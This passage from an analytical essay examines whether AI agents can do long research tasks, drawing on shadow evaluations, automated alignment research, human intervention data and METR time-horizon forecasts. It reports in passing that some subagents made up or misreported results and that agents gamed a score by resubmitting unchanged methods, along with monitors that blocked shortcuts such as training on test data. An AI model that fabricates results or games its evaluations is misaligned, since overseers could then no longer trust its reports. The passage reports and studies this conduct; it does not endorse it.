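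The gain may not have come from dividing the work, however. Three rounds involve nine sessions, and ten rounds involve thirty. A single agent told only to test and improve the program for nine sessions might have gained nearly as much. The tester may also have contributed more than the planner. Removing one role at a time while holding total tokens fixed would separate these effects.

Yan and colleagues also let the loop build a first-person shooting game over several days and more than 70 rounds. People supplied only the general requirements, although the agents had extra tools for finding and creating images and sound. The researchers describe a playable game with a coherent story and polished graphics. Its quality is largely a matter of opinion, because there was no original to compare it with and no hidden test. They have published the game and the full record of its development, so readers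 can check the description by playing it.

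## Open-ended research and the effect of human checkpoints

Research often has no hidden test to run against. A scientist can't use a script to check whether a question is worth asking or whether an experiment answers it, and usually relies on the opinions of other researchers, which take hours or days to form. If quick tests explain much of the success on large software projects, the same models should do far worse on open-ended research, even with generous budgets.

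### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents with a method they call shadow evaluation. They give an AI agent the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, then ask the paper's authors to grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

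The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models take on and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of prediction model have shifted. For each paper's question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls, a GPU budget for experiments, and full use of a computer and the web. It could hand work to subagents and send its drafts to several AI reviewers.

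The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results, although 9 of 11 collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the graders gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the detector paper 1 out of 6 ("strong reject").

Both graders found the agents' early ideas similar to their own first approaches, but the agents dropped their best ideas after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One grader, David Africa, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded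 each one.

The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later identified, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less. The reviews listed the fatal faults among many small ones, and the agents gave them all about equal weight. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

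These failures are hard to blame on a lack of task splitting. The agents regularly gave jobs to subagents, and the orchestrator caught all five cases in which subagents made up or misreported results. The agents could also have asked a subagent with an empty context window to start again from the original question, but they rarely did. Lost context doesn't seem to be the main explanation either. A software fault forced 14 fresh starts in the detector run and only five in the personas run, yet the two papers failed in much the same way.

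Two cases can't establish a success rate. Before the runs, the collaborators gave a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If each paper independently had that chance, both would fail about half the time. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have affected how they designed the study and interpreted the logs. The agents had to submit a paper whatever they found, which may have pushed the detector agent towards its negative result.

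A weak scaffold is a less likely explanation. The team repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, which made the model continue whenever it stopped early. This agent found real data that had shifted, an improvement on the first run. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving almost nothing to test its chosen solution at a larger scale, and again contributed nothing new.

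In a third case, with a less severe result, Ryan Greenblatt had an AI try to improve something in AI development that people had already optimised well. He estimates that it made as much progress as a strong professional would make in between a few days and a bit over a week, while the same set-up did months of useful work on each of his software projects. The research went slowly because the AI was poor at finding good ideas, choosing among them and deciding how long to spend on each. It mostly made small adjustments and waited for experiments to finish. Some of the difference must come from the choice of task, since it's hard for anyone to improve something that is already close to its best.

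He had more success with small, fairly well-specified AI safety projects, where the AI could do pieces that would take a person a day to a few weeks. He often made up for its poor judgment by having it do the work much more thoroughly, including a lot of low-value work. This overhead gives the reduction claim some support, because plentiful AI labour can partly replace good choices. It works only if the AI has the resources to try the bad ideas as well as the good ones.

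### Research with a score

The same model did much better when it had a number to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave Opus 4.8 ten known faults of language models to reduce, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or revealing private information. Public tests already measured each one. The work went in short, separate rounds:

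1. Four agents surveyed the literature on the fault.
2. Five researcher agents, working in parallel, read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked.
3. A monitor read the code and rejected forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
4. The agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored it.
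5. The agent posted the result for the others to read, then began again in a fresh session, with a file listing what it had already tried.

The scoring made it hard to succeed by fixing only the easiest part of a fault. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score of 1 the new model had closed:

$$c = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

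They then combined the n tests by multiplying the results and taking the nth root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one test and 10% on two others scores 20%, although the ordinary average is 33%. If a method closes none of the gap on at least one test, its combined score is zero.

The agents made progress on all ten faults, and their top methods also beat the untrained model on a previously unseen test. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair contest, because the people couldn't see a score and revise, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

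This is good evidence that some research reduces to a chain of short tasks. No session needed more context than was recorded in the file, the forum and the leaderboard. People contributed at the beginning, by deciding what to measure and making sure the tests were sound. The agents in the shadow evaluations, by contrast, had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

A score also has to arrive quickly. An agent with 48 hours can fit in dozens of 30-minute training runs, but only one experiment that takes two days. Chen and colleagues expect this to become a problem for faults that appear only after an AI has worked for days. Scoring also encourages cheating. The researchers caught it in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents tried. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier result.

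Research at AI companies probably includes both kinds of work. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Dwarkesh Patel thinks this research resembles the mathematics that current models are good at, where great persistence turns up many easy gains. His description fits Chen and colleagues' agents well but not the shadow evaluations, because the agents there stopped pursuing their best ideas after a few hours.

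### How often people step in

In practice, companies rarely leave a research agent alone for six days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers six months in which the company's own researchers gave tasks to coding agents. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam reads a chart from the same report as showing that agents succeed without help 80% of the time only on tasks of about 15 minutes.

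These figures look as if they describe different systems, but they come from the same data. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and to estimate how long a person would have needed, and it left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. The difference comes from what is counted. OpenAI's figure covers only successes and gives the share that involved help. Naam's covers all tasks and gives the share that succeeded without it. If s is the overall success rate and i is the share of successes with an intervention, the rate Naam uses is

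$$u = s(1-i)$$

For the four-to-eight-hour tasks, i is more than one half, so u is less than one half even if the agents succeeded every time. For tasks under 15 minutes, Naam reads u as 86%. If u falls from there to below 50% for tasks of several hours, it could easily drop to 80% at around 15 minutes.

But u can understate how often agents would succeed if people left them alone. Suppose 80 out of 100 tasks succeed, 45 of them after someone stepped in. Then u is 35%. If the agent would have finished 30 of those 45 anyway, its success rate alone would be 65%. OpenAI doesn't define an intervention, so the term might cover a correction, an extra fact, a change of mind or a simple approval. Naam's 15 minutes is therefore best treated as a low estimate for these tasks. It could still be too high for research in general, since researchers probably avoid giving agents tasks they expect the agents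 to fail.

Naam derives an 80% horizon of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol from its benchmark scores. He compares his figure with this and concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest. He acknowledges that the tasks differ. METR's tasks are self-contained, but a researcher's request may leave out something only she knows, and if she adds it an hour later, the task no longer counts towards u. Part of the sixteenfold gap may therefore come from incomplete requests. Greenblatt estimated a similar kind of gap, for ordinary 50% horizons, at only two- or threefold.

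According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Anthropic's AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development in August 2026 with people supervising only the general direction, up from about 1% earlier in the year. Anthropic describes this as work that Claude "leads", and Naam points out that the company's graph shows no work that Claude did fully autonomously. People still supervised the general direction, which is what the agents in the shadow evaluations got wrong. The 26% is also a share of the work and doesn't measure task length, so Claude could reach it by leading thousands of one-hour jobs or a few that last months.

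AI can speed up research a great deal while people still direct it. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The speedup came largely from people using AI as a research assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

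The size of the speedup is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and adds that the underlying index may exaggerate the real gain because it covers easily checked tasks. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Even a reliable figure would be weak evidence about long tasks, because a person who does all the planning can work twice as fast with an assistant that never handles more than an hour's work at a time.

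### What the person supplies

How much credit an AI deserves for a long task depends on what people did at the checkpoints. They can contribute four quite different things, which the owner of an online shop might express like this:

| What the person supplies | What she might tell the AI | What a success is then evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Error detection | "The refund totals are wrong." | The AI can find the cause, repair it and do the rest of the project |
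| Choice of direction | "Stop building your own stock system and connect to the warehouse's." | The AI can carry out a plan that someone else chose |
| Missing knowledge | "The payment service sometimes reports the same sale twice." | The AI can use a fact that it may have been unable to discover or remember |
| Permission | "You can start charging real cards." | Nothing about the person's help, since she has only lifted a restriction |

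Error detection is the only one of the four that can improve the result and still leave the long task to the AI. If a person reports that the refund totals are wrong, the AI still has to work out why and correct them without breaking something else. A good set of tests could have reported the same error, so the success doesn't depend on a person.

When a person chooses the direction, they take over the hardest part of the task, as the person who supplied the lemma did in the domino puzzle. It is less clear whether a person who supplies missing knowledge is doing part of the AI's work. A human programmer would also need her client to tell her that the shop will sell abroad, so a fair comparison would give the AI that fact too. But if the AI learned about the duplicate sales in week two and the owner has to remind it in week six, the owner is giving it help that a competent worker on a three-month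 project wouldn't need.

Permission is different because even a perfect system might need it. OpenAI's researchers still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a model. If many of the interventions in OpenAI's data were approvals, the high intervention rate would mostly reflect company rules, but if most gave the agents new directions, it would be strong evidence that the agents can't yet do half a day's research by themselves.

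A person who only checks for errors can still do much to direct a project if she checks often enough. Suppose the AI offers a plan at each of 20 checkpoints, and the project's owner only says yes or no. If the AI always responds to a no by switching to its one alternative, her answers select one of 2²⁰ routes through the project, or about a million. She may have made every important decision without proposing anything. So it matters whether the person at a checkpoint is judging finished work or the AI's next move.

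The shadow evaluations show that detecting errors is not enough. People stepped in three times, to patch the software fault, extend the deadline by 24 hours and ask for a clearer rewrite, and the AI reviewers found errors in round after round. The papers still failed because the agents needed someone to tell them which criticism mattered most and when to return to an abandoned idea. If a supervisor had checked in after 14 hours and asked for all six approaches to be retested on real data, the detector paper might have been much better, but she would have supplied the judgment that the study was meant to test.

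Human reviewers may also miss the errors. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research on AI safety could look convincing and still contain serious mistakes that neither people nor agents notice. They are concerned about vague, hard-to-supervise tasks, where even an honest system could leave its supervisors falsely confident. Adding more checkpoints won't help if the reviewers can't tell good research from bad.

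Greenblatt's experience is more encouraging about whether supervisors can detect mistakes. The mistakes he saw were often obvious to someone who knew little about the project, usually because the AI had lost track of its larger purpose. This is partly why he recommended brief daily tips. He also found that the AIs weren't very good at using advice, so a supervisor who spots a mistake quickly may still have to explain it several times.

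### Varying the help

Companies' usage data can't separate these effects, because people choose when to step in. They may help most often on the hardest tasks, which would make help look harmful, or give up on hopeless tasks without helping, which would make help look useful. To separate the effects in an experiment, researchers have to decide in advance which runs get help.

Chen and colleagues tested whether it helped to give agents a research direction. They started 30 runs from an idea written by an experienced researcher and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Agents that received an idea had to try it faithfully before they could change or abandon it. Both groups read the same literature and worked on the same seven faults, and their scores were similar. Giving each of five agents a different human idea didn't help either.

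So human direction may add little when a score quickly shows which ideas work. This fits the view that a test that is easy to run can replace much of a supervisor's work. But each person made only one suggestion, at the start, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if people gave suggestions every day, or if there were no score.

Researchers could adapt shadow evaluations to test this. They could take a few dozen questions from unpublished papers and randomly assign each agent to work alone, receive only a list of errors, or receive errors and advice on what to do next. They could also vary whether the help came every eight hours or every two days, and have graders score the papers without knowing which condition each came from. If a list of errors helped almost as much as advice, the case for long-task competence in research would be much stronger, but if only advice helped, the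 competence would be largely the adviser's.

OpenAI could run a cheaper test on its own researchers' tasks. In a small random sample of cases where someone sends a correction, the software could let a copy of the agent continue without it. OpenAI could then measure the share of copies that succeeded anyway, which is missing from both its own figure and Naam's.

The frequency of checkpoints also limits how much labour AI can save. Inside Anthropic, human review of code has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If people must do a fraction f of the original work themselves, and AI does the rest k times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

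$$\frac{1}{f + (1-f)/k}$$

However large k becomes, the speedup can't exceed 1/f. If a supervisor spends 15 minutes on every eight hours' worth of work, f is 1/32, so the job can go up to 32 times as fast, and the 500-hour shop takes about 16 hours of her time. If the AI needs five minutes of help with every 15 minutes' worth of work, the limit is a factor of three, and she spends 167 hours on the shop.

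## What this means for dating AGI by task length

A forecaster can estimate when long-horizon AI will arrive by extending a curve of the length of tasks AI can complete until it reaches a month or a year. The main objection is that this date could be too late, because a scaffold might complete a month-long project earlier by splitting it into day-long pieces. The date could also be too early if the system still needs a person to choose its direction every few hours.

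### What METR's tasks leave out

METR has good reason not to count tasks that split trivially as long tasks, such as a search through ten million words that many people or parallel model calls could share. Otherwise, any system that could answer one easy question would get an enormous time horizon from a long enough list of such questions.

But the rule also makes METR's horizons poor evidence about months-long projects that split easily. Someone who uses the curve to argue that AI is years away from doing such projects assumes they resemble the tasks METR kept.

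METR excludes long tasks only if they split trivially into shorter ones, so its figures still depend heavily on which long tasks it picks. It worked with Epoch AI on MirrorCode while looking for longer tasks. A METR researcher later said that the MirrorCode tasks were less representative of the existing suite, and that AI systems seemed to have partly mastered them while the tasks were still in development. A suite full of such tasks would probably have given the same models much longer horizons.

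On METR's current task suite, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, about ten times the longest horizon the suite can reliably measure.

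*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents newer evidence from METR's tests of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and some that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models were weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, for instance, its staff considered none of the results useful.

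Longer tasks let METR measure longer horizons, but it has to estimate more of the task lengths because paying people to spend weeks on a test task is expensive. Before the update, one of its researchers thought METR might be able to tell whether the next year's AI made people ten times as productive, but not whether its horizon exceeded 200 hours. If he is right, nobody will be able to say with much confidence when a system's horizon passes one month.

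### Turning gaps into months

Suppose the horizon for one kind of work is g times as long as for another, and both double every D months. The shorter one then reaches any given length later by

$$\text{delay} = D \log_2 g$$

Estimates of the doubling time D vary. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives seven months since 2019, possibly falling to four months in 2024. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated 196 days for the whole period and 89 days since 2024.

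Greenblatt estimated that horizons were 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas than on METR's suite. That is 4.3 doublings, or a lead of about 17 months if horizons double every four months. The lead is about 13 months if the doubling time is 89 days and 28 months if it is 196 days. He also estimated that horizons on AI companies' internal tasks were two to three times shorter than on METR's suite, a lag of four to six months at the four-month doubling time.

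Naam's figures imply much longer delays. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. These horizons are 33 and 41 times shorter than he would expect from the models' benchmark scores. In 2025, a METR author put the gap at 40 to 100 times for computer tasks that depend on seeing the screen, though models may have narrowed it since.

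| Kind of work | Horizon compared with METR's | Doublings | At four months each | At 89 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily checked software, few new ideas (Greenblatt) | 20 times longer | 4.3 | 17 months earlier | 13 months earlier |
| Internal tasks at AI companies (Greenblatt) | 2 to 3 times shorter | 1 to 1.6 | 4 to 6 months later | 3 to 5 months later |
| Internal tasks at OpenAI (Naam) | 33 times shorter | 5.0 | 20 months later | 15 months later |
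| Internal tasks at Google (Naam) | 41 times shorter | 5.4 | 21 months later | 16 months later |
| Visual computer use (METR) | 40 to 100 times shorter | 5.3 to 6.6 | 21 to 27 months later | 16 to 19 months later |

A single curve can therefore give a date that is too late for some work and too early for other work. If a forecaster starts with Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles it every four months, the curve reaches 167 hours in May 2027. On Greenblatt's estimates, AI had already passed 167 hours on easily checked software tasks, such as rewriting a program, by the end of 2025, about a year and a half before the curve's date. He estimates that it will pass 167 hours on ordinary internal work at AI companies in autumn 2027, several months after that date.

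Part of the difference between Naam's and Greenblatt's estimates may come from how they count human time. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, that could explain a factor of ten in the gap. The remaining gap would be 3.3-fold, a delay of about seven months, close to Greenblatt's estimate.

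The choice of success rate matters as well. OpenAI reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve to each month's pair of figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October, or one doubling every five months. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two figures a month are very few for such a fit, but the result is consistent with Naam's claim that the gap at 80% is growing. If so, the horizon on OpenAI's own work trails the horizon on METR's suite by a fairly stable delay at 50%, but by a delay that grows every month at 80%.

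Errors in measuring the horizon can shift a date just as much. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, spans 3.7 doublings, or 15 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between the people METR timed would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five months. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, or one to two months. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses different machine-learning tasks and has models estimate the human times, gives Opus 4.6 about 38 hours, three times METR's figure.

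These sources agree much more closely on how fast horizons are growing. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, and the WeirdML horizon doubles every 4.8 months. So forecasters know the growth rate much better than the current horizon length.

The conversion also assumes that every doubling takes the same time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are barely more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI might catch up faster than the table suggests on kinds of work where it manages only a few minutes. Doublings may also get easier at the long end, if systems learn to keep correcting their own mistakes. One of the time horizon's creators pointed out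 for METR that changing only the assumption about doubling times can move the AI Futures timelines model's date for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

### Why t-AGI avoids part of the problem

Richard Ngo's definition is less affected by easy tasks, because a t-AGI has to beat most experts on most cognitive tasks. A system that finishes a month-long rewrite but fails at most other month-long jobs isn't a 1-month AGI, so projects that split easily can't bring the date forward unless they make up a large share of the work. The hardest projects can't delay it either. If one month-long task in ten resembles Steven Byrnes's lidar project, 1-month AGI could arrive while AI still fails at all such tasks.

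The definition also doesn't specify how the system gets its results. In the discussion of *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Byrnes called it cheating to give the human a one-second limit but not the AI. Ngo replied that this was the point of the framework, which compares what AI can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time. A scaffold that runs a thousand short sessions can therefore be a 1-month AGI. If most month-long tasks do split into day-long pieces, the definition will give the right date, and forecasters who looked only at how long one session stays coherent will have got it wrong.

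If all long tasks can be split into pieces of some fixed length without too much overhead, a system that can do those pieces will reach every higher level of Ngo's scale at about the same time. If the guess that eight-hour pieces are long enough is right, the first 1-day AGI would also be a 1-year AGI once someone had built the scaffold. But the pieces can't be arbitrarily short. Ngo judged that the systems of 2023 were already 1-second AGIs, so if one-second pieces were long enough, those systems could have done a year's work with a good scaffold. Epoch AI calls a similar argument about automating the economy absurd, because splitting work that finely makes the pieces depend heavily on context and makes it hard to tell which of them caused a success or failure.

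Ngo also proposed an extension, the (t,n)-AGI, which beats any group of n people working together for time t. When he thinks about superintelligence, he usually has in mind a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. The extension could help show how well different kinds of work divide among people. Twenty experts working for a day put in about as many hours as one expert working for a month. On a rewrite, the twenty might achieve nearly as much as the one, so an AI would need about the same ability to beat either. On the lidar project, twenty newcomers would get little done in a day, so an AI could beat them long before it could beat one person who had a month.

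### What remains of the objection

Forecasters use software horizons as a stand-in for Ngo's scale, and the objection is sound when applied to this substitution. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two models with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

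The definition is weaker on cost, because it sets aside how much computing power the AI uses. A scaffold that uses 100 times the normal labour may still need only a tiny share of the world's supply, but an employer's budget is much smaller than the world's. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of AI already cost $2,400 at list prices in October, and use at the 90th percentile cost $23,000. A 1-month AGI that depends on splitting tasks very wastefully could therefore exist well before most employers would pay for it.

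Ngo's definition also doesn't settle whether a system with human checkpoints counts. A fair rule would give the AI and the expert the same help, such as facts from the client and an occasional talk with a manager. If the AI also needs a person to choose between its plans every day and the expert doesn't, only the AI and that person together can do the task. The pair might reach the one-month mark long before the AI alone does, and a forecaster who doesn't say which date they are predicting could be wrong by years.

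### What better measures would cost

One solution is to measure a separate time horizon for each kind of work. METR's 2025 comparison did this for areas including self-driving and computer use, but many of the benchmarks had less reliable data than METR's software tasks. Collecting better data is slow. People at METR spent several person-years timing humans on its main tasks, and the set of timings was incomplete. Testing one model takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks.

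The categories may also have to be narrow. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 25% of jobs writing code to run finished models. If these jobs were equally long, METR's curve would imply a horizon about 17 times longer for monitoring. That gap is almost as large as Greenblatt's, and it occurs within a single company. Some work may not have a useful horizon. In SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, a job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and whether a model succeeded.

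The decomposed time horizon would remove much of the difference between kinds of work. If relays on easily checked software need shifts of 24 to 40 hours, that software's lead over METR's suite shrinks from 17 months to between four and seven. But measuring the decomposed horizon directly would be expensive. In the invented example of a 320-hour rewrite, a relay of people on one-hour shifts needed 6,400 hours. At $100 an hour, the relay would cost $640,000, compared with $32,000 for one programmer, and researchers would need several relays to find the shortest shift that works. They could save money by using AI sessions instead of people, but then they would be measuring how well AI hands over its work. The measured horizon would also change whenever the price of AI labour changed how much overhead people would accept.

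Reporting the scaffold and the human input with every figure takes much less work. METR already chooses a scaffold for each model by testing on a small set of tasks. The choice seems to matter little on METR's suite, where tests of Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools, found no significant difference from METR's own scaffolds. On ARC-AGI-3, however, GPT-6 Astra's score depended so heavily on the harness that a score reported without naming the harness is almost meaningless.

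Human input is harder to record. Counting interventions is not enough, because a better AI might need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways that take longer to sort out. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that measured active human time instead. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and gave each person eight hours of active time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The same method could measure how many minutes a person spends on each month-long task that an AI completes.

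Counting minutes doesn't show what the person contributed, though, so a useful report would also have to separate the corrections, directions, missing facts and permissions they gave. For work inside AI companies, that information would have to come from screen recordings or detailed logs, which companies might refuse to share because they would contain unreleased research.
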